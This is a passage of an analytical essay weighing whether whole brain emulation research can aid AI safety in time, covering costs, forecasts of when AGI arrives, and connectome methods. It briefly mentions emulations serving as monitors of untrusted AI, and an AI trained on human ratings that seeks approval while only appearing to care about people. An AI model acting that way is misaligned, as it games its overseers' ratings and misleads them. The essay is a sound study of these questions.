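The moratorium has to start at the right moment too. The 7 to 20 months begin only when AI can remove the non-physical bottlenecks. If governments stopped AI development before that point, people would have to do much more of the neuroscience themselves, and a human emulation could again be decades away. If they waited too long, the dangerous systems might already exist. The agreement would also have to let laboratories keep using very capable AI for brain research while banning them from improving it.

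Research done today would help in this scenario by shortening the build. If the build takes 12 months, each month saved raises the chance of finishing in time by at most about three percentage points. Djbinder expects all the field's work before AGI to save only half a month to three months, which is one reason the memo's estimate of cost-effectiveness is low.

That calculation treats the length of the moratorium as fixed in advance, but governments might be more willing to keep it in place if a trustworthy alternative were only a few months away. If so, early progress would be more valuable than the model implies, though this is speculative.

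### What one would cost to run

If an emulation is ready in time, running it at human speed would, by Djbinder's estimate, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres.

The estimate starts from the more detailed of two human brain models in the review by Zanichelli and colleagues. The computer updates each of 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, which takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. An H100 can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second on this kind of work, because its fastest circuits are for a different kind of mathematics. So the simple version needs

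(1.4 × 10¹⁹) ÷ (6.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 209,000 chips

for the arithmetic, and more than that to move the data around.

Most of those updates change nothing, because neurons in the cortex typically fire only one to five times a second. A program that updated a synapse only when a signal reached it would cut the total work by a factor of 10 to 50. Memory would then be the limit, because the state of all the synapses, including what they need for learning, takes up about 3.5 petabytes. Each chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing that state takes roughly 40,000 chips. The lower figures assume that engineers can also delete many of the weakest synapses without changing the person, which nobody has shown in a detailed brain simulation.

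Djbinder made these estimates with a lot of help from the AI model Claude. The biggest unknown is how much time the chips would lose passing signals to each other, and no published benchmark covers a system of this size. The true cost could easily be several times higher or lower.

On these numbers, emulations would cost far more than human workers. Each would cost $40,000 an hour to run and could think at up to about five times human speed, so an hour of human thought would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior knowledge worker. Emulations would also be few. The forecast that djbinder uses puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. One per cent of that would run about 50 emulations, which at top speed could do the thinking of 250 people. This weakens Salamon's idea of using many fast copies as monitors.

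A cost of $40,000 an hour doesn't rule out using a few emulations as very trusted overseers. Running one all year would cost about $350 million, which a government could afford if the alternative were handing control to an AI system it didn't trust. But living people can also do this job, so the emulation would have to offer something they can't, such as thinking five times faster or applying the same person's judgement in 20 places at once.

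A low-fidelity emulation would probably be much cheaper to run, because it would be an ordinary neural network on ordinary AI hardware. Engineers could also train a smaller network to imitate a finished high-fidelity emulation. Djbinder guesses that the smaller network could reproduce the next few seconds of behaviour at reasonable cost, but is much less confident that it could reproduce how someone's beliefs and memories change over months or years. Either way, the developers would be relying on imitation again, and would lose much of the reason for trusting an emulation over other AI.

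### Whether a copied person would be trustworthy

In the table of benefits that Rao reports, the workshop participants wrote that emulating humans with high enough fidelity solves alignment because such emulations are aligned with humans.

Djbinder doubts that the fidelity would be high enough. People can lose a large amount of brain tissue and still think and speak, which suggests fast signalling between neurons tolerates errors. Learning and mood seem much more delicate. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, some sedatives stop them forming memories, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how they think. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might therefore seem like the right person at first and gradually turn into someone else, as though it had been taking a drug for months.

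Supporters could answer that people would test the copy before relying on it. At the workshop, Randall Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation proposed checking reconstruction methods against neural systems whose structure researchers already know. The eventual goal is a model of a particular animal that reproduces one of its memories. An emulated mouse that knew its way around the original mouse's maze would be impressive evidence of a faithful copy, but much weaker evidence about temperament. Slow changes would also take time to observe. Even at five times human speed, an emulated person would take 73 days to live through a year.

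Even a perfect copy of a person would have ordinary human faults, and nobody has ever lived in a situation where others could copy them, speed them up and put them in charge of powerful AI. Djbinder adds that developers can see much more of what goes on inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have put far more effort into aligning and testing the language model.

The point about visibility seems weaker than the rest, because an emulation is software too. Mineault argued at the workshop that scientists working with virtual brains can observe their full state, repeat an experiment exactly and disable one part to see what changes. Testers could put an emulated person through the same crisis a hundred times with small variations, which they can't do with a living candidate. They would still have to interpret billions of neurons, but large AI models are hard to interpret too.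 Such tests would raise serious moral questions if the emulation could suffer.

Even some people who find the idea promising don't think starting with human values is enough. Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford told the workshop that a successful emulation should begin with the values of a biological human. But if emulations can copy themselves, the ones that spread best will become more common, and the population's values may drift. Avramidou thinks people could shape the environment to encourage cooperation. At $350 million a year per copy, uncontrolled copying wouldn't be an early problem, but it could become one if running costs fell.

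*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true human emulation might increase its own intelligence and then somehow stop AGI from killing everyone. But if small chemical changes can alter someone's personality, a large increase in intelligence could alter it far more. Improving itself might let an emulation keep up with the best AI systems, which would otherwise soon overtake it, but people would have less reason to trust that it still had human values.

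Eon makes a different case. It wants emulation so that humans can flourish in a world that already has superintelligence. That could be a good reason to develop the technology, but it assumes that humans survive the transition.

Emulation looks most useful for the transition itself if attempts to align ordinary AI have visibly failed. A slightly imperfect copy of a decent person would then compare well with the alternatives, and governments would have a reason to stop AI development long enough to make one. Djbinder estimates the chance of a world like this at about 1%, multiplying a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle by a 10% chance that countries could then sustain a moratorium. Both numbers are guesses, and someone who put each at 30% would get 9% and might reasonably want a small emulation programme as a hedge.

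## The case that early outputs will not help either

If a human emulation comes too late, the case for the research depends on its intermediate outputs, and there are serious reasons to doubt that those will help either. The field may be too small to produce much in the time left. Stronger AI may soon redo the work, or cheaper methods may already answer the same questions. Successful outputs may also mostly help AI developers build more powerful systems, which would count against the research.

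### Too few people to spend the money

In the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, Djbinder expects a gift of $1 billion to have basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. The memo estimates that spending on emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so the gift would be 10 to 50 times that. Djbinder still thinks it is far too optimistic to expect the gift to buy a decade or more of progress, because the field is tiny and it takes years to hire and train more people and to build laboratories for them.

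The memo also estimates how much a grant made now would shorten the work of building an emulation after AGI:

| Grant | Time saved |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 months |
| $100 million | 0.3 months |
| $1 billion | 0.5 months |

Djbinder guesses that a hundred times as much money would produce about three times the benefit. Benefit here means progress towards a full emulation, so funders can't use the estimate to value a dataset. But it shows how quickly Djbinder expects the field to run out of good ways to spend money.

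Past projects have been slow. The best-known map of mouse visual cortex, which combines wiring with recordings of activity, took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception in the mouse*. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* says the fruit fly connectome took over a decade and cites a Wellcome Trust projection of 15 years and $10 billion for a whole mouse brain.

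The best reply is that those teams spent much of their time inventing methods that later teams can reuse. IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, an essay by Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne, says that new microscopes and software are lowering the price of a mouse connectome to tens of millions of dollars. At that price, a funder needs only one well-run project and doesn't have to enlarge the field first. Schons adds that the work is scattered across academic laboratories and needs industrialising. If poor organisation is a large part of the problem, money could help sooner than we would expect from the number of trained people.

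Flourish, a company that has raised $500 million to develop AI inspired by the brain, offers some evidence about how fast this work can go. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* reports that the company has recruited more than 20 leading specialists and is buying electron microscopes. So a rich enough employer can assemble a team, but Flourish still expects a full analogue of the human brain to take 7 to 10 years. Its hiring may also make recruitment harder for others, including any safety project, which would want many of the same people. Astera (2025), a research institute with more than $600 million for a new neuroscience programme, plans to spend the money over a decade.

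Slow hiring delays most projects but doesn't make them pointless. In the earlier illustration, transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and a dataset takes three years to produce and two to adopt. If the team first needs two years to hire and set up, the chance that the dataset is adopted before transformative AI arrives falls from 59% to 48%. A funder can avoid much of this delay by paying existing laboratories to extend work they already do, though a limited number of laboratories can take the money.

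### Stronger AI may redo the work

Djbinder expects AI to supersede most of the field's pre-AGI work, and proofreading illustrates why. Experts correcting software's tracing of neurons in a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion person-hours. Djbinder thinks AGI would probably remove this bottleneck completely. Anyone who funds a large proofreading team today may be paying for work that software will do almost for free in a few years.

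According to IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, a team from the Janelia Research Campus and Google has already mapped a male fruit fly's brain, relying almost entirely on AI for the reconstruction. One model filled in the tissue missing at the seams between blocks, and another traced each neuron through the images.

But neither model had data to work on until people had sliced a fly's brain and imaged the slices. The main reply to the replacement argument is that somebody still has to collect physical data, however good AI becomes. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of further progress in studying brain wiring, partly through better simulations and predictive models of circuits. Those models need maps to learn from, so better AI would make good maps more valuable.

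Gerry Rubin, a senior author of the fly study, told a story that supports the same point. When he arrived at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Britain in 1971, colleagues had bought a giant computer to assemble the worm's connectome. After about two years they realised it was nowhere near powerful enough, and they had to give up on the software. The images were still good, so they printed them and traced the neurons with coloured markers.

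Collecting physical data early may save less time than this suggests, though. On Djbinder's figures, 20 electron microscopes need about four years to image a mouse brain, so 240 could do it in four months. Intelligence can't make a microscope scan much faster, but an economy with very capable AI could probably build many more microscopes. Extra resources can't shorten the weeks it takes to prepare tissue or the months it takes to grow neurons, but these delays are shorter than the years of imaging. Having the images ready in advance might therefore save an AI-run project months, even if people had spent years collecting them.

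The images also have to contain the right information. Electron microscopes can't tell many receptor proteins apart. Antibody stains used with expansion microscopy can identify four to six kinds of molecule in one pass, and up to 20 over several rounds. Djbinder warns that nobody can know whether a mouse connectome includes the molecules an emulation needs until researchers understand how neurons work and change. This matters less for someone who only wants to know which neurons connect to which.

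Simulation could replace some laboratory measurements, but for now it costs far more. Measuring how one neuron responds to a stimulus costs roughly $30 to $100 in a large automated laboratory. Simulating the changes in one small part of a neuron would cost between $20,000 and $2 million with today's algorithms, even if engineers first adapted the software to run on AI chips. A capable AI could probably make the simulation much cheaper, but it would have much less room to reduce the cost of growing a neuron.

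How much replacement matters depends on how much time passes between AI becoming able to redo the neuroscience and the decisions that settle how safe the transition is. If the gap is only a few weeks, there is no time to redo anything, so the early results are all anyone will have. If it is several years, AI can repeat nearly everything. Early data look most valuable compared with early theory when the gap is a few months. So people who expect a very fast transition have less reason to worry about replacement, but more reason to worry that the first results won't arrive in time.

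### Cheaper ways to learn what people value

Many proposals for using brain data in AI safety assume that brains contain information about human values. But language models and living people already provide much of this information more cheaply, including through experiments in which participants must spend money or effort to act on a value. Djbinder thinks these sources are good enough that even a finished emulation would probably not add much early in the transition.

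A reader's review of *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* suggests that an AI system could study emulations and infer human values from them. But the same system could learn from billions of living people without anyone scanning a brain, which is a strong objection to using an emulation as a reference copy of human values. The objection is even stronger against recording brain activity just to find out which outcomes people prefer, since researchers would normally have to check their interpretation against what people say or choose.

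Supporters reply that what people say and do doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. Suppose two people each return a lost wallet, one out of concern for the owner and the other to look honest. They may give the same answers to a survey about lost wallets and behave the same way whenever someone is watching.

AI developers face a similar problem. If people rate a system's answers and training rewards high ratings, a system that seeks approval could score as well as one that cares about people. A better description of human values wouldn't fix this, because the difficulty is getting the system to adopt them. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne look to the brain for help. They point out that today's AI systems learn from reward signals, yet no scientist has a wiring diagram of the reward circuits that make mammals mostly cooperative. This is the main reason for wanting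 to map reward circuitry, which surveys can't do.

I don't want to leave the impression that only neuroscience can study motives.

Researchers can also study them through behavioural experiments, such as leaving wallets where nobody seems to be watching and seeing who returns them. A wiring map also needs a lot of interpretation. Steven Byrnes, who wants such maps, admits in the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* that a connectome won't by itself show which cells are responsible for compassion. Even if researchers found those cells, they would still have to turn the finding into a way of training AI, which learns differently from a child.

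In the same discussion, the essay's author doubts that studying rewards would be enough. The author worries about reflective stability, which is whether a mind keeps its values as it learns more and changes itself. The author thinks research that avoids asking how intelligence works is probably safe, but for the same reason probably can't answer this question. Byrnes replies that people hand the world to their children without solving that problem first, and that giving AI a good disposition is a reasonable aim. The author answers that children have human values because they are human, but a newly designed mind may not have them. That seems right, so a mechanism that makes people kind might not do the same for a very different mind.

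### The outputs that work may do harm

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses "partial brain emulation" for anything that captures part of what makes human brains powerful, including an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. A human emulation needs nearly all the parts, and some are much harder than others, so researchers would probably have many of them for years before they had the rest. The essay says that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that most projects that make progress will land in that range.

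Machine learning could make this worse. A team that can't measure how neurons change over days might train that part of its model to perform well instead. Training a model to be useful is easier than making it work like a human brain, so the result could be more capable but less like a human brain. Others could then copy the method, or take an emulated mouse brain, enlarge its cortex and train it further.

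Some AI developers would certainly be interested. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that Flourish is valued at $2.5 billion. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) commits more than $1 billion over a decade to brain-inspired AGI that is meant to be safe and aligned. Astera also expects principles found in the brain to guide the design of its AI models.

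Djbinder nevertheless estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AI forward by only about a day. The calculation multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the grant's share of a year's relevant neuroscience funding:

3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

A year of neuroscience speeds AI up by about 11 days, or 3% of a year. The grant pays for 7% of that year's work, so it speeds AI up by about 0.8 days. The low estimates, 1% for the speedup and 5% for the grant's share, give about 0.2 days. The high estimates, 10% for each, give about 4 days.

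The 3% is a judgement based mainly on history. Djbinder generously credits neuroscience with about 20% of the major advances over the history of deep learning, but only about 5% over the past 15 years and almost none in the past five. The 7% depends on which research counts. The calculation assumes $1–2 billion a year, but the memo elsewhere gives $0.5 billion for basic neuroscience, and using that figure would raise the answer to about two days. The calculation comes from one of the memo's appendices, which Claude mostly wrote.

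Those uncertainties matter less than the use of an average. The harm essay accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, but attributes this to neuroscience not having got far enough. Low past influence is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after a breakthrough. Djbinder considers a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years, which raises the 3% to 10% and the answer to about 2.6 days. But that is an average. The grant would have roughly a 1 in 700 chance of bringing AI forward by five years, and little effect otherwise. Even that assumes the grant's chance of causing the breakthrough is proportional to its budget. The chance could be much larger for a project on how the cortex learns, and much smaller for a map of the hypothalamus.

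Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, also hopes that nobody reverse-engineers the cortex soon, but doesn't think a whole-brain connectome would help much with this, because it is a snapshot that doesn't show learning as it happens and because small laboratories have already studied the cortex's local circuits in great detail. The harm essay finds this argument somewhat plausible for connectomics but remains sceptical.

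A project that can't produce anything before transformative AI arrives also can't do much to speed that AI up. A critic who argues that a project will produce nothing in time therefore has a weaker case that it will dangerously accelerate AI.

### Which outputs are most exposed

Slow hiring and replacement by stronger AI affect every output, though to different degrees. Substitution mainly threatens outputs meant to reveal what people value. Harm depends on whether an output helps explain how brains learn and solve problems. The table gives the objection that looks most serious for each output.

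| Output | Most serious objection | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of brain activity | Substitution | Surveys and behavioural tests may provide much of the same information |
| Connectomes of regions behind innate drives | Absorption | A team needs microscopes, staff and probably several years |
| Measurements of update rules | Harm | They could show AI developers how brains learn |
| Digital twins | Replacement | Stronger AI could train better ones from the same recordings |
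| Emulations of small animals | Harm, if they can learn | Other people could enlarge them and train them further |
| Methods for analysing large networks | Replacement | They consist mostly of software and theory |
| Brain implants | Absorption | Engineers have to develop the devices and test them in people |

Update rules are the hardest case. Almost nobody is working on them, and the experiments take months even with AI's help, which is a good reason to start early. But update rules are also the output that a company trying to copy the brain's learning methods would probably want most.

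## How the AI and brain emulation schedules compare

An emulation comes too late only if transformative AI arrives first, so the argument depends on forecasts for both technologies. Both forecasts are very uncertain, and AI forecasters often mean different things by "AGI".

### When people expect powerful AI

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) in April and May 2026. Under the institute's demanding definition, a system counts as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

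The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. But the panel's experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI in 2040 will be at least as important as agriculture. This is closer to the definition of transformative AI than AGI is, so the AGI dates probably overstate how much time the panel thinks is left before transformative AI.

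People at AI companies expect powerful AI much earlier. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said AGI was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Ten months before, he had said five to ten years. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) says he defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to get governments and the public to take AI more seriously.

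Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff in August 2026, and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. In a second public survey in September, the figure was 44%. A Nobel-level discovery is much narrower than AGI, but some other answers are closer to it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, the median staff member expected AI to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030. Staff answers also implied economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, which would certainly count as transformative. The public's answers implied 5.4%, and actual growth last year was 2.2%.

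The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today, so they mainly disagree about how fast it will improve. Anthropic's staff have better information because they often try models before release. But TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* points out that they work for a company whose value depends heavily on high expectations.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives separate dates for different AI milestones. One is the "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. A later milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader commenting on the August update, *Q2.5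 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), noted that Kokotajlo's median for that was less than two and a half years away. The August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would make the real dates later.

Several forecasters moved to even earlier dates in November 2026, after a report from METR, which measures AI capabilities. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up of these changes by thezvi, puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Unless someone tries to slow AI down, thezvi would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

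| Forecaster | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the panel | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens this century |
| Median superforecaster on the panel | The same | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Median member of Anthropic's staff | AI does 95% of the work of developing a new model | End of 2030 |
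| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| thezvi | AI that fully automates AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

Recent track records favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it would probably take six to 18. Multiplying Hassabis's two to three years by the same factor of one to three gives two to nine years, or about 2028 to 2035, though a rule that worked for six-month predictions may not work for longer ones.

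The panel also predicted the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median prediction was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. The panel could still be right about 2050, because AI might master programming long before the last few occupations on the list. But I put more weight on the earlier dates than on the panel's.

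### When people expect emulations

Schons gives estimates for three sizes of brain. A well-validated emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, could exist within three to eight years, for around $100 million. If that works, a first convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

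Schons calls these numbers optimistic and highly uncertain. The costs could easily be ten times higher. A mouse emulation could take ten years longer and a human emulation 20 to 50 years longer, so the human range runs from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. Nobody has yet met the condition, and a failure with fish or flies would delay both the mouse and human emulations.

The estimates are also for a generic human brain. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many people because they won't have enough from any one person, and thinks copying a particular person, with their memories and personality, is a further and more speculative step. This matters because much of the original safety case was about copying someone people already trusted. A generic emulation might have ordinary human drives, but nobody would know its character in advance.

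The Foresight workshop, Flourish and Eon all expected faster progress. But Flourish and Eon have an obvious interest in predicting fast progress, and Flourish's planned brain "analogue" may not be an emulation. The Allen Institute's estimate of a few decades is much closer to Schons's.

### Where the dates overlap

The table below compares Schons's dates with two AI schedules. The first is the expert panel's, with linear interpolation between the years the panel gave, and it includes a 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The second stands in for the company dates, which aren't full probability distributions. It assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and that the yearly chance stays at about 16% after that.

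| End of year | What might exist by then | Chance AGI is still to come: panel | Chance AGI is still to come: company-style dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Fly or fish emulation, if quick | more than 80% | 59% |
| 2034 | Fly or fish emulation, if slow | more than 80% | 25% |
| 2039 | Mouse emulation | 80% | 11% |
| 2048 | Human emulation, optimistic date | 64% | 2% |
| 2068 | Human emulation, 20 years late | 38% | less than 0.1% |
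| 2098 | Human emulation, 50 years late | 21% | practically zero |

On the panel's dates, there is almost no gap. A human emulation in 2048 would have about a two-in-three chance of arriving before AGI, and if the three dates for human emulation are equally likely, the chance is about 41%. On the company-style dates, AGI arrives about two decades before a human emulation, even if the emulation work goes well. So someone who trusts the panel would give close to even odds that a human emulation will arrive too late, while someone who trusts the companies would think it very likely.

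Small animals are different, because a fly or fish emulation has a reasonable chance of arriving in time on either schedule.

These calculations treat the two dates as independent, but AGI would speed up brain research. If AGI came in 2029 and Djbinder's 7 to 20 months of laboratory work followed, a human emulation might arrive in the early 2030s rather than the late 2040s, though still after AGI. Schons doubts that AI will help this much, because emulation requires dozens of interdependent steps, tissue chemistry can't be rushed, and people learn much of the craft through years of work in a laboratory.

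Emulation research's dependence on AI also weakens the panel's case for emulation. If AGI is 25 or 30 years away, researchers will have less help from AI until then, and the late 2040s may be too optimistic for emulation as well.

### Ten years of growth

Growth rates are another way to compare the two fields. If something doubles every *d* years, then in ten years it grows by a factor of

2^(10/d)

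Applied to the doubling times in the NeuroAI roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, this gives:

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once with electrodes | 5.2 years | about 4-fold |
| Neurons recorded at once with imaging | 1.6 years | about 76-fold |
| Computing used for AI, slow estimate | 10 months | about 4,000-fold |
| Computing used for AI, middle estimate | 8 months | about 33,000-fold |
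| Computing used for AI, fast estimate | 6 months | about 1 million-fold |

Better algorithms widen the gap further. *Что будет после AGI* (2026) describes an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, who estimates that effective computing for AI has grown at least tenfold a year for the past decade. Effective computing includes improvements in algorithms as well as extra hardware. Computing per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year, training algorithms became three to six times more efficient each year, and higher spending accounted for the rest. Another ten years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective computing by ten billion.

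This matters most for anyone who wants to influence AI systems with brain recordings. A set of recordings that is large compared with today's training data could be tiny compared with the training data in use by the time it is finished. Simply waiting for recording methods to improve is therefore a poor strategy if timelines are short.

But the comparison is little help in predicting when researchers will finish an emulation, because a brain is a fixed target. A 76-fold increase on today's record of a million neurons would be 76 million, slightly more than a whole mouse brain. The trend will probably stop well before that, since light doesn't get far enough into brain tissue. The number of neurons also doesn't measure recording speed. Schons estimates that recording a whole mouse brain properly would take 14 billion measurements a second, and a human brain 17.2 trillion, while the best methods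 now manage something like a million. Data rates have grown about a thousandfold in 40 years. At that pace, full recordings would become possible in 55 years for the mouse and 96 for the human, which is why people hope to infer most of the activity from wiring and molecules instead.

A single invention can also match decades of ordinary progress. Mapping the first worm's wiring cost about $16,500 per neuron. The figure is now about $100 for small animals such as flies, so the cost has halved roughly every five years. PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing tool from Google, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. For that one step, a reduction that large would have taken more than 30 years at the old rate.

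Using 33,000 times as much computing doesn't make an AI system 33,000 times as capable or as dangerous. The growth rates suggest that AI will change faster than neuroscience, but we can't use them to predict the year either field will reach its goal.

### How long AI developers take to use neuroscience

Even a dataset finished in time has to reach AI developers, and in the best-known case of neuroscience influencing AI, that took decades. In papers from 1959 and 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere within a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima published an artificial network with a similar arrangement in 1980. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and banks used such networks to read cheques in the 1990s. Such networks became the standard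 method for image recognition only after one of them won a major competition in 2012. It took 18 years to get from the 1962 paper to a working model, and 50 to get to general use.

Some of that delay arose because the networks needed fast graphics chips and millions of labelled pictures, which developers now have. Ideas can also move from neuroscience to AI faster. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind published a way to stop a network from forgetting old tasks, citing experiments from 2009 and 2015 on how mouse synapses preserve a learned skill. That is a lag of two to eight years, although it takes longer for a published method to become one that developers use in their main products.

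It is often hard to tell whether an idea appeared first in neuroscience or in AI. DeepMind's 2013 game-playing system learned by replaying stored experiences, which resembles what rats' brains do during sleep. Neuroscientists reported that replay in 1994, but the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already described the machine-learning technique in 1992. With dopamine, the influence ran mostly from AI to neuroscience, as neuroscientists in the 1990s used an existing theory from reinforcement learning to explain their recordings.

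These examples are all successes. Most findings about the brain never reach AI practice, so the typical lag is much longer than in these famous cases.

AI developers quickly adopt research that fits their existing systems and improves results they already measure. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017. OpenAI had used it to train its first GPT model by June 2018, and Google was using it in search by the end of 2019. Developers might adopt a training dataset in a standard format about as quickly if it clearly improved a model. They could not use a new account of how the hypothalamus produces social drives until someone turned it into a training method.

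In the earlier illustration with a 10% yearly chance of transformative AI, replacing the two-year adoption lag with Fukushima's 18 years cuts the dataset's chance of being in time from 59% to 11%.

### What would change the comparison

The most obvious possibility is a slowdown in AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as hoping for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A modest slowdown would help early outputs but make little difference to full emulation. If it removed two years of risk from the same illustration, the dataset's chance of being finished in time would rise from 59% to 73%, while the chance for a human emulation that needs 22 years would rise only from about 10% to 12%.

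AI progress might also be slower than forecast. Hassabis lists continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. If 2029 ends without anything like AGI, his current forecast will have been wrong and the panel's dates will look more credible.

The emulation result to watch for is Schons's condition: a fly or fish emulation that learns from experience and matches real animals across many behaviours by about 2029. Meeting it would make a mouse emulation in the 2030s look plausible, though a human one would still be a long way off. If an accurate model of a neuron turns out to require hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few, all the dates would move back.

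The adoption lag may be the easiest of these to change. Before a project starts, a developer could agree with the scientists on which data it would try, in what format, and what improvement would persuade it to keep using the data. If nobody wanted the data, the scientists would find out while they could still collect something else.

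## Which wiring maps can be finished in time

Connectomes have a good chance of being finished early because researchers make them from dead tissue and don't need a working emulation first. Worm and fly connectomes are done, and several teams have started on parts of the mouse brain. Their progress over the next 5, 10 or 20 years depends mainly on how fast they can image tissue and how much human labour it takes to correct the results.

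### From brain to map

After preserving the brain, technicians stain it so that cell membranes stand out. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) describes newer stains that spread evenly through a whole mouse brain.

A machine with a diamond knife then shaves the tissue into slices 30 to 40 nanometres thick and collects them on tape. One such machine can cut about 4,000 slices a day, each about a square millimetre in area. At that rate, slicing a mouse brain would take more than eight years, though wider blades would shorten this. Slices also fold, tear and get lost, and each lost slice leaves a gap in every neuron that ran through it.

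Next, an electron microscope photographs the slices. A group at Princeton has four microscopes, adapted from commercial machines for about $500,000 each. They should photograph a cubic millimetre of tissue in 37 days if they run 65% of the time. Software then aligns the photographs.

The next step is tracing the neurons. Google's flood-filling networks start from a single pixel inside a neuron and work out which other pixels belong to the same cell (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Other software finds the synapses, and people then proofread the result. Schons estimates that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is bigger and has many more branches.

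Expansion microscopy uses a gel to swell the tissue to between 4 and 24 times its original length, so that light microscopes can replace electron microscopes. The tissue also needs far fewer cuts, but nobody has a reliable way to make them, either before or after expansion. Large brains would certainly need cutting, since a human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres long.

### Electron microscopy against expansion microscopy

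Collins and colleagues compared the fastest published example of each method. A voxel is the smallest block of tissue that the microscope records separately.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel size | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 nm | 12.4 × 12.4 × 30 nm |
| Price of one microscope | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Time for one microscope to image a mouse brain | 140 years | 4.7 years |
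| Time for $100 million of microscopes to do it | 8 months | 5 days |
| Molecular information | Very little | Proteins that antibodies can label |
| Track record | All the complete connectomes so far | Small pieces of mouse tissue |

Both times are optimistic. The eight-month estimate seems to be based on electron microscopes that never stop, and at 65% running time they would need about a year. The five-day estimate depends on using the microscope with 4.5-fold tissue expansion, which nobody has tried. The microscope imaged tissue expanded twofold, which was enough to follow axons but not some of the dendrites and synapses. Collins and colleagues calculated the time for 4.5-fold expansion, assuming that the gel didn't distort the tissue and the stains stayed bright.

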